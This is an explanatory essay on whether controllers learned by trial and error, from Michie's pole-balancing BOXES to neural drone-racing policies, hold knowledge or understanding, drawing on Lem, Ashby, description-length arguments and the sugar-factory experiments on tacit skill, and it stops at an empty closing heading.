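# Control skill learned by trial and error, and whether it counts as understanding

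## Controllers, trial-and-error learning and kinds of knowledge

A controller, which engineers also call a regulator, is a device or program that reads measurements of a process and chooses actions to keep the process where someone wants it. Thermostats and autopilots are examples. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule the controller follows, often after working out the equations of the process. Trial-and-error learning, or reinforcement learning, instead produces a controller by letting a program act, scoring the results, and making the actions that scored well more likely. It has produced controllers for walking robots, racing drones and the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research.

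At the A2RL x DCL Autonomous Drone Championship in 2025, a neural network outperformed human world-champion pilots, according to *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on vision-based racing. The network turned the state of the aircraft into flight commands without the usual chain of hand-designed controllers. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a similar network. It takes in 24 numbers, which describe the drone's own motion and where the current and next gates are. These pass through three layers of 64 artificial neurons, and four motor commands come out. Counting three hidden layers and a separate output layer, the network has 10,180 adjustable numbers. Nobody chose them by hand, and they don't translate into advice one pilot could give another.

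Does such a controller know something about flying that people do not, and does it understand flying? The answers can differ, because plenty of people ride bicycles without understanding why a bicycle stays up. Both questions are still open, although the Polish writer Stanisław Lem was already discussing regulators of this sort as "black boxes" in the 1960s. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that current networks often do reach a kind of understanding, and disputes the view that they are elaborate curve fitters.

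### The feedback loop

Every controller discussed here works in a loop. Sensors measure a process, such as a drone in flight or a vessel of reacting chemicals. The controller uses the measurements to pick an action, the action changes the process, and the sensors measure again. There is also a target, such as a temperature to hold or a score to maximise. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, contrast this closed loop with open-loop control, which sends a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what happens. For example, a washing machine that runs for forty minutes whether or not the clothes are clean is open-loop.

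The mapping from situations to actions is the controller's policy. In the older engineering approach, a person derives the policy. Suppose a reaction vessel is unstable, so that any deviation from the target temperature grows by a fifth every minute unless someone intervenes. Write *s* for the deviation and *a* for the correction that the heater or cooler applies:

next *s* = 1.2 × *s* + *a*

The engineer chooses the policy *a* = −0.7 × *s*. Substituting it gives next *s* = 0.5 × *s*, so a deviation of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. To prove stability in general, control theorists look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the controller is running. The square of the deviation works here because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. The engineer can also work out what untried policies would do. Any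 multiplier between 0.2 and 2.2 would have worked, but at 2.3 the deviation would change sign each minute and grow.

Real processes are rarely so obliging. Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning by Doing*, list the usual steps: pick a class of models from what is known about the problem, fit the unknown parameters to data, compute a controller from the model, test it, and go round again if the result disappoints. For linear systems this is well-understood work. For nonlinear ones many methods exist, but each suits particular settings, and sometimes nobody knows even the right class of model. (Engineers do have some ways round this. The PID controller, a standard industrial device that reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, needs no explicit model of the process.)

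Trial-and-error learning replaces the derivation with a search. The designer specifies the available actions and a reward, a number that scores each step, and the program adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The designer mainly gives up the proof that the controller is stable or safe. According to Vernade and colleagues, the control community expects such mathematical guarantees, while the reinforcement learning community has mostly judged its methods by performance on benchmarks, often in simulators where a crash does no damage. The case for learned controllers on performance is strong in at least some fields. In drone racing, they have consistently beaten classical optimal control, according to *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025).

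A controller can learn by trial and error even when people understand the process it controls. The *MonoRace* policy trained in a simulator that somebody had to write from the physics of flight. Its makers had a workable model of how a quadcopter responds to its motors, but they lacked a good policy for racing one until a search found it. For a plant that nobody can model, people lack the model as well as the policy.

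### BOXES, a learner with a table

Pole balancing became the standard small problem in the field. A cart runs on a short straight track and carries a rigid pole on a hinge. The controller can push the cart left or right, always with the same force, and the attempt ends when the pole falls or the cart hits the end of the track. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published a program called BOXES that learned to balance the pole.

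Four measurements describe the situation: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. Michie and Chambers divided the range of each into a few bands, and every combination of bands made one box. Three bands for each measurement, for example, would make 81 boxes. For each box, the program recorded how often it had used each of the two pushes and how long the pole had then stayed up. When the system entered a box, the program chose the push with the better record, with some allowance for a push it had seldom tried. After a failure, the program revised the records of the boxes the system had passed through. As the records filled up, the pole tended to stay up longer.

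An engineer could have solved the pole-and-cart problem on paper with textbook equations of motion, but BOXES did not use them. The motive, according to UNSW's *BOXES Learning to Control a Pole and Cart*, is that many processes are too complicated to model accurately, but a program can still learn to control them by treating them as black boxes.

The result was a table that listed "left" or "right" for each box. A person could read every entry, but the table contained nothing about gravity or momentum, and the only reason given for any entry was the record of past attempts. Michie and Chambers did supply some knowledge at the start by choosing the four measurements and deciding where to divide each one into ranges.

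The hard part of the task is working out which push caused a failure, because a failure usually follows a long run of pushes, most of them harmless. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Barto, Sutton and Anderson published an influential learner for the same task in 1983. It balanced a simulated pole as a by-product of avoiding a penalty signal that arrived when the pole fell. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) used that learner to balance a physical pole in real time, the first such case they knew of.

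### One learning update

Modern methods handle credit assignment with values. The value of an action in a given situation is an estimate of all the reward that will follow it, with later reward counting for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full amount, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. If the pole-balancer receives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if the pole never falls. A value of 2 corresponds to roughly two more steps before the fall.

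Suppose the table holds the value 2 for pushing right in some situation. The program pushes right, the pole stays up, and it receives a reward of 1. It is now in a new situation, where the better of the two pushes has a value of 4 (about five more steps). Under the rule called Q-learning, the program first computes a target from what has just happened:

target = reward + discount × best next value = 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

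Then it moves the old value part of the way there. The learning rate sets how far, and here it is 0.5:

new value = old value + learning rate × (target − old value) = 2 + 0.5 × (4.6 − 2) = 3.3

The value moves only halfway because a single observation may be misleading. Repeating the same observation with the same figures would raise the value to 3.95, then to 4.275, and so on towards 4.6. The 4 in the calculation is itself an estimate that later experience will revise. The effect of a fall, or of a long survival, spreads back through the table one step at a time, and the program never has to judge a whole attempt at once.

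The update rule is based on the Bellman optimality equation, which Vernade and colleagues set out in full. Under the best policy, the value of a situation equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the situation that action leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. Computing this average requires a model of the process. The update rule needs no model because each update uses the single outcome that occurred, and the outcomes average out over many repetitions.

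The policy follows directly from the values, since it is to take the action with the highest one. Suppose pushing left in the original situation had a value of 3. Before the update, the program preferred left and tried right only because such programs occasionally make exploratory choices. After the update, pushing right has a value of 3.3, so the program now prefers right. All of the learning consists of many changes like this one.

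### From a table to a network

A table works for a pole on a cart but is impractical for the racing drone, which has 24 inputs. Even ten bands for each input would give 10 to the power 24 boxes, most of which the drone would never visit. Designers therefore use a neural network instead. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network takes a situation as input, and its last layer gives either the values of the actions or the action itself.

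Learning now changes the network's weights. In the example above, the value was 2.6 short of its target. In a table, learning would correct only that entry, but a network shifts many of its weights slightly, which raises its output for that situation and also changes its outputs for similar ones. This can let it act sensibly in situations it wasn't trained on, but learning in one situation can also worsen its performance in another.

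Many systems use two networks, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates values. Vernade and colleagues give the theorem that makes this practical. With it, the direction in which to change the actor can be calculated from the policy and the values alone, without equations for the process. *MonoRace* used proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can move at each update.

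Nobody can read the weights as rules, although in one sense they already are rules. For any given set of switched-on neurons, a network of this type reduces to a plain linear formula, much like the −0.7 × *s* of the reaction vessel. But 192 neurons allow up to 2¹⁹² combinations of on and off, and even the small part of these that a real network uses is far too many to list usefully. A single weight also has no meaning of its own in the way that 0.7 does, because its effect depends on all the other weights.

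Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the difficulty in terms of compression. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Centuries of instructional books on Go have not produced a short set of rules for playing at the top level, and a network that plays at that level has a great many weights. Its engineers have a complete description of the network but could not explain how it preferred one move to another, except by pointing to the weights. They understood the short program that trained the network far better than the network itself. Researchers have since learned to read some quantities out of trained networks, so the prospects for understanding them are better than they seemed in 2019.

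Learned controllers also vary in how opaque they are, and designers can sometimes choose a readable form. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) used trial-and-error methods to search among short equations and small sets of readable rules, and found policies that balanced the pole well. One of their equations, learned from recordings of people playing the balancing game, worked on a physical cart at the first attempt. These results show that a learned controller can be readable, but pole balancing is an easy problem. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) still calls the lack of interpretability a fundamental obstacle to using learned controllers safely in the real world.

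### Kinds of knowledge

Philosophers distinguish knowing that from knowing how. Knowing that is knowledge of a fact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How* gives the example of knowing that Ithaca is in New York State. Knowing how is the knowledge of someone who can swim or play the piano. Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous in 1949, and philosophers still dispute whether knowing how reduces to knowing that. The entry's swimming example shows why it seems not to. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but still can't swim.

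Something similar happened with Ace, a table-tennis robot from Sony that learned its shots by trial and error in simulation. NDTV's *This Robot Can Defeat Elite Table Tennis Players In Real Time* reports that Ace beat three of five elite amateurs and lost to both professionals it faced. Sony says it has beaten professionals since, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). The former Olympian Kinjiro Nakamura saw Ace play a shot he had thought impossible, and concluded that a human might manage it too. Watching taught him that the shot could be made, but not how to make it.

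Tacit knowledge shows in performance, but its holder cannot fully put it into words. In the classic statement of the idea, *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance, and that a rider may even have an entirely wrong theory of balancing and still "go on cycling". In his view, even a pupil who is taught a skill must discover for himself what the teacher could not tell him.

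Explicit understanding is understanding that a person can state, justify, teach and apply to new questions. The engineer with the reaction vessel has it, and so does the car mechanic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

Understanding why something happens means grasping what it depends on. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, gives the example that a person can know that an eclipse occurred without understanding why. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, insists that one must grasp the right explanation, not merely have it. A child who has memorised a sentence about the moon's shadow may not grasp the explanation it gives.

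The people who build the racing drone know that it flies well and know how to train another, and they can explain in general why the training tends to improve a policy. But they lack an explicit account of why the drone's network takes a particular gate the way it does. The network flies the course, which is the everyday test for knowing how. It has no explicit understanding as defined above, because it can produce only four motor commands. Whether it has tacit knowledge is harder to say. Polanyi's cyclist relies on an awareness of his own muscular acts while he attends to the ride, and it is far from obvious that anything in the network corresponds to awareness. But Polanyi also held that this awareness can lie at levels altogether inaccessible to consciousness, so his account does not obviously exclude the network.

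## What it means to call a controller's knowledge non-algorithmic

Stanisław Lem expected engineers to build regulators that nobody could explain, and he thought they could do without an explanation. He argued this in two passages of *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book of speculation about future technology, called "The Intelligence Amplifier" and "The Black Box". His central claim, in Joanna Zylinska's English translation, is that a black box "cannot be programmed with an algorithm". Taken literally, this is false of a neural network running on an ordinary computer chip, because the chip only executes programs. Several weaker claims are true of at least some learned controllers, and Lem's examples support two of them.

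### Lem's jumper

Lem started from a puzzle about building a machine cleverer than its maker. If the engineer writes out a plan of action for the machine, the plan limits how clever it can be. Lem proposed that the engineer could instead treat the machine as a black box and care only whether the right outputs followed from the inputs. The machine didn't have to be electronic. One of Lem's examples was a tank of ciliates (single-celled organisms) that had swallowed powdered iron with their food. An experimenter could influence their movements with a magnetic field, and so had a system with inputs and outputs without knowing how a ciliate works.

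Lem also compared two ways of crossing a ditch. The conventional engineer won't jump until he has measured gravity and the strength of his muscles and worked out the movements of his body. The other man just jumps, and if he lands on the far side, he has solved the problem. Lem granted that the jumper's brain carries out an extremely complex sequence of mathematical processes. The jumper can't write them down, because different parts of the brain handle symbols and control the jump. Lem wanted the amplifier to turn inputs into outputs as the jumper's nerves do, without putting anything into words.

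"The Black Box" applies this to regulators of production, transport or medical treatment. People once understood what their tools did and how they were built. In an industrial society, somebody understands each device, though nobody understands them all. Lem foresaw regulators that nobody would understand, including their designers. He thought designers would not know the function linking inputs to outputs mainly because they would not need to, not because finding out would be impossible.

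Lem defined an algorithm as a repeatable prescription that gives the steps of a task and predicts everything that will happen. Anyone who has the algorithm for a process can learn all its later stages, within certain limits. Lem argued that brains, societies and very large black boxes have no algorithms, because a society that faces the same situation twice need not behave the same way.

*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) credits Lem with anticipating deep learning. Lem expected machine intelligence to come from something like evolution, and he saw promise in perceptrons, the trainable networks of his day. But he took the idea of the intelligence amplifier from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whom he credited.

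### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) disputed the argument that a machine can do no more than its designer because it can select only what he made it to select. He wrote that medieval engineers must often have argued in the same way that no machine could amplify a man's power, because no machine gives out more work than the man puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal into a factory furnace releases the coal's much larger store of energy with a small effort, without violating the conservation of energy.

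Ashby thought selection could work the same way, and he took problem-solving to be selecting the right answer from the possible ones. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000). Similarly, a designer can make a small selection by choosing the test that a solution must pass, and leave the large selection to the machine.

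Ashby had already built a small example, the homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of components that acted on one another, and the goal was to keep four needles stable at their central positions. Whenever they were not, the machine changed its internal settings until they were, drawing on about 300,000 combinations taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would succeed.

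Lem held that the engineer has to give up writing programs for the machine, whereas Ashby held that the engineer still writes one, for trying things and testing them. Reinforcement learning works as Ashby described. People wrote the Q-learning update, which is an algorithm in the strictest textbook sense, but they did not write the policies it produces. Ashby also recommended searching in a fast model of the problem instead of in the real thing, as *MonoRace* did by training its drone's network in a simulator.

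### Whether a trained network follows an algorithm

The *MonoRace* network meets most of Lem's definition because it computes motor commands by a repeatable, step-by-step prescription. With its weights fixed and any random exploration switched off, the same 24 input numbers always give the same four motor commands. A person with a printout of the weights could work out the commands by hand, using 9,984 multiplications and about as many additions.

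Lem's definition combines instructions for the controller with a forecast of the whole process, but a controller can have the instructions even when nobody can make the forecast. The drone's controller doesn't predict everything in advance, because the drone's path also depends on the air, the battery and the position of the gates. The same is true of a thermostat. Its rule takes one line to write, but nobody can use it alone to predict when the heating will come on next January.

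Lem's point about societies has a similar answer. A system can behave differently in two situations that look the same if something inside it has changed. BOXES, the pole-balancing program of 1968, might push left from a box in one attempt and right from the same box in the next because its records had changed, but the program and records together still determined the push. Adding randomness doesn't make a controller's knowledge non-algorithmic either. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) define an AI system as a computable function whose inputs include a sequence of random numbers, and they point out that anything implemented on a computer must be computable.

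Lem saw some of this himself. Later in the same chapter he remarked that people use "nonalgorithmic" loosely, and that whether the word applies depends on whether an algorithm may be altered by feedback while it runs. He thought the choice was to some extent arbitrary. It is less arbitrary once the different things people might mean are separated:

- *Unwritten*: no designer wrote the policy in advance.
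- *Unstated*: nobody has so far put the policy into a rule that people can follow.
- *Incompressible*: the policy has no short statement.
- *Uncomputable*: no computer program could carry the policy out.

Nobody writes down a policy learned by trial and error before the learning produces it. This is the sense of "non-algorithmic" that Lem's puzzle about the clever machine supports, and it already applied to Ashby's homeostat. We can infer little from it about whether people can understand the result. Hein and colleagues used trial and error to find short equations for balancing a pole, which nobody had written before the search but anybody could read afterwards.

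The jumper's knowledge is unstated because neither he nor anyone else can yet give the rule for his skill. That would change if someone extracted a rule from it. The racing network is a less clear case. Its engineers can print every weight, which nobody has done for the jumper's brain, and in that sense they have stated the policy completely. The network's knowledge is unstated only if a statement has to be something a person can reason with.

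Neither of Lem's arguments shows that a policy is incompressible or uncomputable.

### Uncomputable knowledge, and Lucas and Penrose

Some philosophers and scientists believe that human thought goes beyond anything a program could do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known argument for this view in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued for it too. The argument relies on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it.

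Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's version. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures all her reasoning. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but by Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove it. So F does not capture all her reasoning.

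The standard reply is that she doesn't know her reasoning is sound, or even consistent. She can prove that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the system can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, she would have to know that she is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* also cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who argued that people can believe false ideas to be true, so their mathematical understanding need not be consistent. Koellner notes that Gödel himself did not argue that his theorems show the mind cannot be mechanised.

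The reply does not prove that minds are computable. It removes one reason for thinking that they are not. Even a successful argument would concern mathematicians, and would leave a digital controller as computable as before. (Lem's ciliates are not digital, so their computability doesn't follow from the way they were built. He offered no reason to doubt it, though.)

### How long a policy is

A policy's description length is the number of bits in its shortest complete statement. For a pole balanced on a cart, dividing each of the four measurements into ten bands gives 10,000 boxes, and a policy assigns a left or right push to each. One bit per box, 0 for left and 1 for right, specifies any such policy in 10,000 bits.

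Suppose a learned policy nearly always pushes towards the side the pole leans, and this rule gives the right entry in 99% of the boxes. The rule and a list of the 100 exceptions then describe the policy completely. Picking out one box among 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so 100 of them take about 1,330. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 525 bits and leaves roughly 800. Another 14 bits give the number of exceptions, and the rule takes about 290 bits as ordinary text. The total is about 1,100 bits, a ninth of the size of the original table.

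The saving shrinks quickly as the rule gets worse:

| Boxes where the rule is right | Exceptions | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100 | about 800 |
| 90% | 1,000 | about 4,700 |
| 75% | 2,500 | about 8,100 |
| 60% | 4,000 | about 9,700 |
| 50% | 5,000 | about 10,000 |

A rule that is right nine times in ten shortens the description of a policy by only about half, because the exceptions must still be listed. If the exceptions follow a pattern of their own, a second rule can shorten that list. A rule that does no better than chance makes the description slightly longer than the plain table, because the rule itself must be stated too. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses the same kind of two-part accounting for the measurements a regulator receives: a model, then whatever the model fails to predict.

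Trial and error can easily learn a policy that no shorter rule can express. Suppose a coin toss had fixed the correct push for each of the 10,000 boxes, and the program received a score immediately after every push. It could try one push in each box, switch where the score was bad, and have a perfect policy after 10,000 trials. Ashby called this selection by components and pointed out that it is much faster than testing whole combinations, of which there are 2 to the power 10,000 here. The resulting policy would almost certainly be incompressible. Like a telephone directory, it would have readable entries and nothing to understand beyond them, so learning 9,999 of them would not help with the last.

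The racing network, by contrast, replaces a table of 10²⁴ boxes with 10,180 numbers, which take about 326,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. Any network that acts well in situations it never met in training must have picked up some regularity, so its policy cannot be incompressible in the way the coin-toss policy is. When people call such a policy incompressible, they must mean that it has no statement short enough for a person to take in. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as something an explanation needs if people are to interpret it, since people can read and remember only so much. Lem had a similar worry about theories produced by machines, because he expected that a machine could simplify its own theory but that each simplified version would still be too complicated for people to grasp.

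### Short programs that are no help

Kolmogorov complexity is the mathematical version of description length. For a string of bits, it is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats Kolmogorov complexity as the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from the model on some inputs.

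The theorem is sound, but its link to mental effort is doubtful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, and AlphaZero's training used no human games. The trained network is large and plays better than any person. Anyone who has the training program and the random numbers it used can regenerate the network exactly, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the combined length of that program and those numbers. The same holds for a racing policy trained in a simulator, once the simulator's code is included. Regenerating a controller that learned on a physical machine would also require its recorded measurements.

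A learned policy can have a fairly short complete description that explains nothing about how it flies or plays. Getting an action from that description requires running the whole training again. Finzi and colleagues conclude that a useful measure of information has to account for the observer's limited computing power. They propose epiplexity, which measures the structure that such an observer can extract from data. For a controller, this suggests asking whether the policy has a short description that a person could use in the time available.

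Suzuki and Wang's main result concerns explanations that reproduce a system's behaviour completely. They prove an inequality that holds up to small terms:

bits lost to poor performance + length of a fully faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the right outputs, given the inputs

The first term is large when the system gives the right outputs a low probability. In a complex environment the right-hand side is large, so either the system performs badly or its faithful explanation is long. The inequality doesn't constrain a single decision between two pushes, since one bit is enough to state the right answer. It matters when the output is long, such as a page of text or the whole pole-balancing table treated as one answer. If the right table has no short description, a good controller has no short faithful explanation. The theorem doesn't identify which control problems are like that, and it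 allows short explanations that are right about most cases or about the cases that matter.

### Why a missing rule proves little

Almost all possible policies are incompressible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies for the 10,000 boxes, and Rao shows that at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. With *k* = 9,990, this means that fewer than one policy in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

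But learned policies come from problems in a world with regularities, so they are not a random sample. Ashby cited an example from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had calculated that building any possible switching function would require an absurdly high number of elements in each relay. Relays were practical anyway because the functions engineers wanted had hidden simplicities. Ashby wrote that functions that looked more complicated tended to have more of these simplicities.

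There is no general method for finding a policy's shortest description, so the matter can't always be settled by calculation. Suppose a program, called the meter, could compute the length of the shortest description of any string. A second program could then try strings one after another, run the meter on each, and print the first string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are too few short programs to describe every string. But if the second program, including the meter, is 100,000 bits long, it is itself a description of that string shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. If the meter is longer than that, raising the threshold adds only a few bits to the program and produces the same contradiction, so the meter cannot exist.

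Running every short program to see which ones print the policy isn't a reliable way to find the shortest description either, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell these from programs that will eventually print it. Any description found sets an upper limit on the shortest length, as Ruffini notes, but we can't in general know whether a shorter one exists. A time limit would make the search finite but still impractical. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen characters of text, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about forty trillion years.

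Pseudorandom generators, used in cryptography, are a sharper example. They expand a short secret key into a long string of bits. If generators as strong as cryptographers assume do exist, then according to Finzi and colleagues no efficient method can tell their output from coin tosses without the key. If such a generator had filled in the 10,000 boxes, every practical attempt to find a rule would do no better than chance, even though the generator and the key together would be a complete and fairly short description. Nobody expects a pole-balancing policy to look like this, but the example shows that a search can fail completely even when a short rule exists.

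A researcher can get a definite answer by asking a narrower question. If a rule has to compare one measurement with one threshold, the pole-balancing table allows only 72 rules (four measurements, nine thresholds for each, and two directions of comparison). A computer can quickly check all of them against the policy and might show, for example, that none matches it in more than 70% of the boxes. A rule of another form might still do better, such as one that adds the pole's angle to a multiple of its falling speed.

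## Experiments on people who control what they cannot describe

Psychologists can study skills that people cannot describe by writing a simple rule for an artificial process, letting people practise controlling it, and then asking them what they know about it. Because the experimenters wrote the rule, they already know that a short statement of it exists and don't have to search for one.

The experiments bear on Polanyi's 1966 claim that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his example that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how. Polanyi also discussed the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness assembles a likeness. A witness who can't describe the nose can still recognize the right one when shown it, so what people can tell depends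 partly on how they are asked.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that learners pass through five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor named, while an expert does so without consulting a rule. The brothers denied that the expert still follows the old rule unconsciously. If they are right, an expert who has to state rules will mostly state a beginner's rules. Polanyi's line is compatible with someone else writing the skill down, but the Dreyfus account makes that much less plausible.

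### The sugar factory

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which people controlled a small simulated system and then answered written questions about it. In the best-known task, the player runs a sugar factory and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. On each turn the player chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and the program reports how much sugar they made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons.

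Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation, with workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons:

output = 2 × workers − previous output

On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moves the output up or down by one unit. Results above 12 count as 12, and results below 1 count as 1.

An obvious first guess is to use 9 units of workers to produce 9 units of sugar. If the previous output was 6, this gives 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. The same workforce then gives 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, and without the random changes the output would alternate between 12 and 6 forever. A high output on one turn lowers the next one, which most people don't expect of a factory.

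Setting the output equal to the target and solving for the workforce gives a rule that works:

workers = (target + previous output) / 2

After an output of 6, the rule gives 7.5, which would produce exactly 9. The program accepts only whole numbers, so the player has to choose 7 or 8 and gets 8 or 10 before any random change. The experimenters counted 8, 9 and 10 as on target. After an odd output, the rule gives a whole number, and the random change can't move the result out of that range. After an even output, the random change moves it out of range about one time in three. Odd and even outputs are about equally common, so a player using the rule is on target about 25 times in 30, and no other policy does better on average.

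Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants significantly better at controlling the systems, but no better at answering questions about them. Explaining the system to participants improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also thought aloud as they worked.

In one question, participants were given a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and had to predict the output if the next workforce were 900. The answer is 12,000 tons, by the calculation above. Across conditions, people who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Buchner and colleagues report that nine of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.31 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The average was significantly below zero, but only one of the ten correlations was significant by itself.

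Broadbent and others took results like these as evidence for two ways of learning. One is selective, takes effort and produces knowledge that people can report. The other passively accumulates information about which events occur together. On the strongest version of this view, the two interfere, so people who get better at controlling the factory get worse at describing it.

### What the players had learned

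The players had not learned the averaging rule, even in a form they couldn't put into words. Buchner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 38 students, who played two blocks of 30 turns. The students were on target about 7.6 times in the first block and 9.1 in the second, somewhat less often than the 1984 participants. The researchers also simulated 5,000 players who always hired 900 workers. These simulated players were on target 10.3 times on average, with individual scores from 0 to 29, because the random changes sometimes shrink the swing between high and low output and sometimes don't. Typical students did slightly worse than these simulated players and far worse than someone using the rule would.

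Participants may have learned particular cases. There are 144 combinations of previous output and workforce, and a questionnaire about the resulting output covers a sample of them. Someone who controls the factory well keeps the output near 9 and uses only about five combinations repeatedly, while someone who controls it badly encounters many more. The bad controller may then answer more questions correctly simply because they have seen more combinations, without any conflict between two kinds of learning.

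The results mostly fitted this explanation. In the second block, students who encountered more different transitions were on target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about transitions they had encountered and 39% of the others. The direct correlation between how often students were on target and how many questions they answered correctly was only −0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

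Buchner and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the students into two groups. In one group of 28, the correlation between control and answers was −0.73. The other ten did either badly at both or well at both, and among them the correlation was +0.61. The −0.73 is weak evidence, because the model sorted students by the same two scores. But the model did not use the number of transitions each student had met, and in the larger group that number still correlated with both scores in the expected directions, at −0.67 and 0.64.

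A second experiment, with 81 people, went partly against the researchers' expectations. Half the participants had a new target in each of three blocks, so they met more transitions than those with a constant target (39.5 on average, against 31.1). The researchers expected them to answer more questions correctly, but they answered fewer, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. The researchers suggested that there had been too many individual transitions to memorise.

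The changing target is also a rough test of what people had learned. Someone who knows the equation can put a new target into the averaging rule and still score about 17 out of 20, while someone who has memorised which workforce suits each output has to start again. In the last block, participants with changing targets were on target 6.3 times out of 20 and the others 7.8 times. Neither group performed like people who knew the equation, and the gap between them is what one would expect if they had memorised the right workforce for only some outputs, and for a single target. Dienes and Fahey also concluded in 1995 that people controlling the factory relied on remembered situations.

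In 1994, Shanks and St. John raised two broader objections to studies of implicit learning. A questionnaire may not ask for the information that guided the performance, or it may not be sensitive enough to detect it. The sugar-factory questions may well have the first problem. Five of the 38 students said that it was important to keep about 900 workers for an output of 9,000 tons. This was a fairly good strategy by the group's standards, but it would not have helped them answer questions about transitions.

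The evidence on sensitivity is less damaging. Buchner and colleagues put half of their questions in a format close to the game itself, showing three consecutive earlier turns in numbers and on a graph. Like the Identikit, this format should have brought out knowledge that a bare question missed. Students scored 2.6 out of 6 on these questions and 2.4 out of 6 on the plainer ones, which was not a significant difference. Overall, they averaged 5 correct answers out of 12, while random guessing would have produced at most 3, even with neighbouring values accepted as correct. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) distinguishes judging awareness by an objective criterion from judging it by verbal reports, and people can do better on one than the other.

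Buchner and colleagues' criticism removes the need for two antagonistic learning processes to explain the negative correlations, but they acknowledged that it doesn't explain away other separations between control and report. The finding that practice improves control without improving answers doesn't depend on those correlations, though one can object that the questions asked for the wrong information. Berry and Broadbent (1987), in *The combination of explicit and implicit learning processes in task control*, also studied a version in which the manager had to stay on good terms with the union, so success depended on some relationships that were easy to notice and others that weren't.

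The sugar factory therefore supports the modest claim that people can get better at controlling a process without getting better at describing it, even when the process has a one-line solution. Their failure to describe the process doesn't show that the task is irreducible, or that they had the solution. A memorised table could also be written down, and for a single target it needs only twelve entries, one for each previous output.

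### Operators who think aloud

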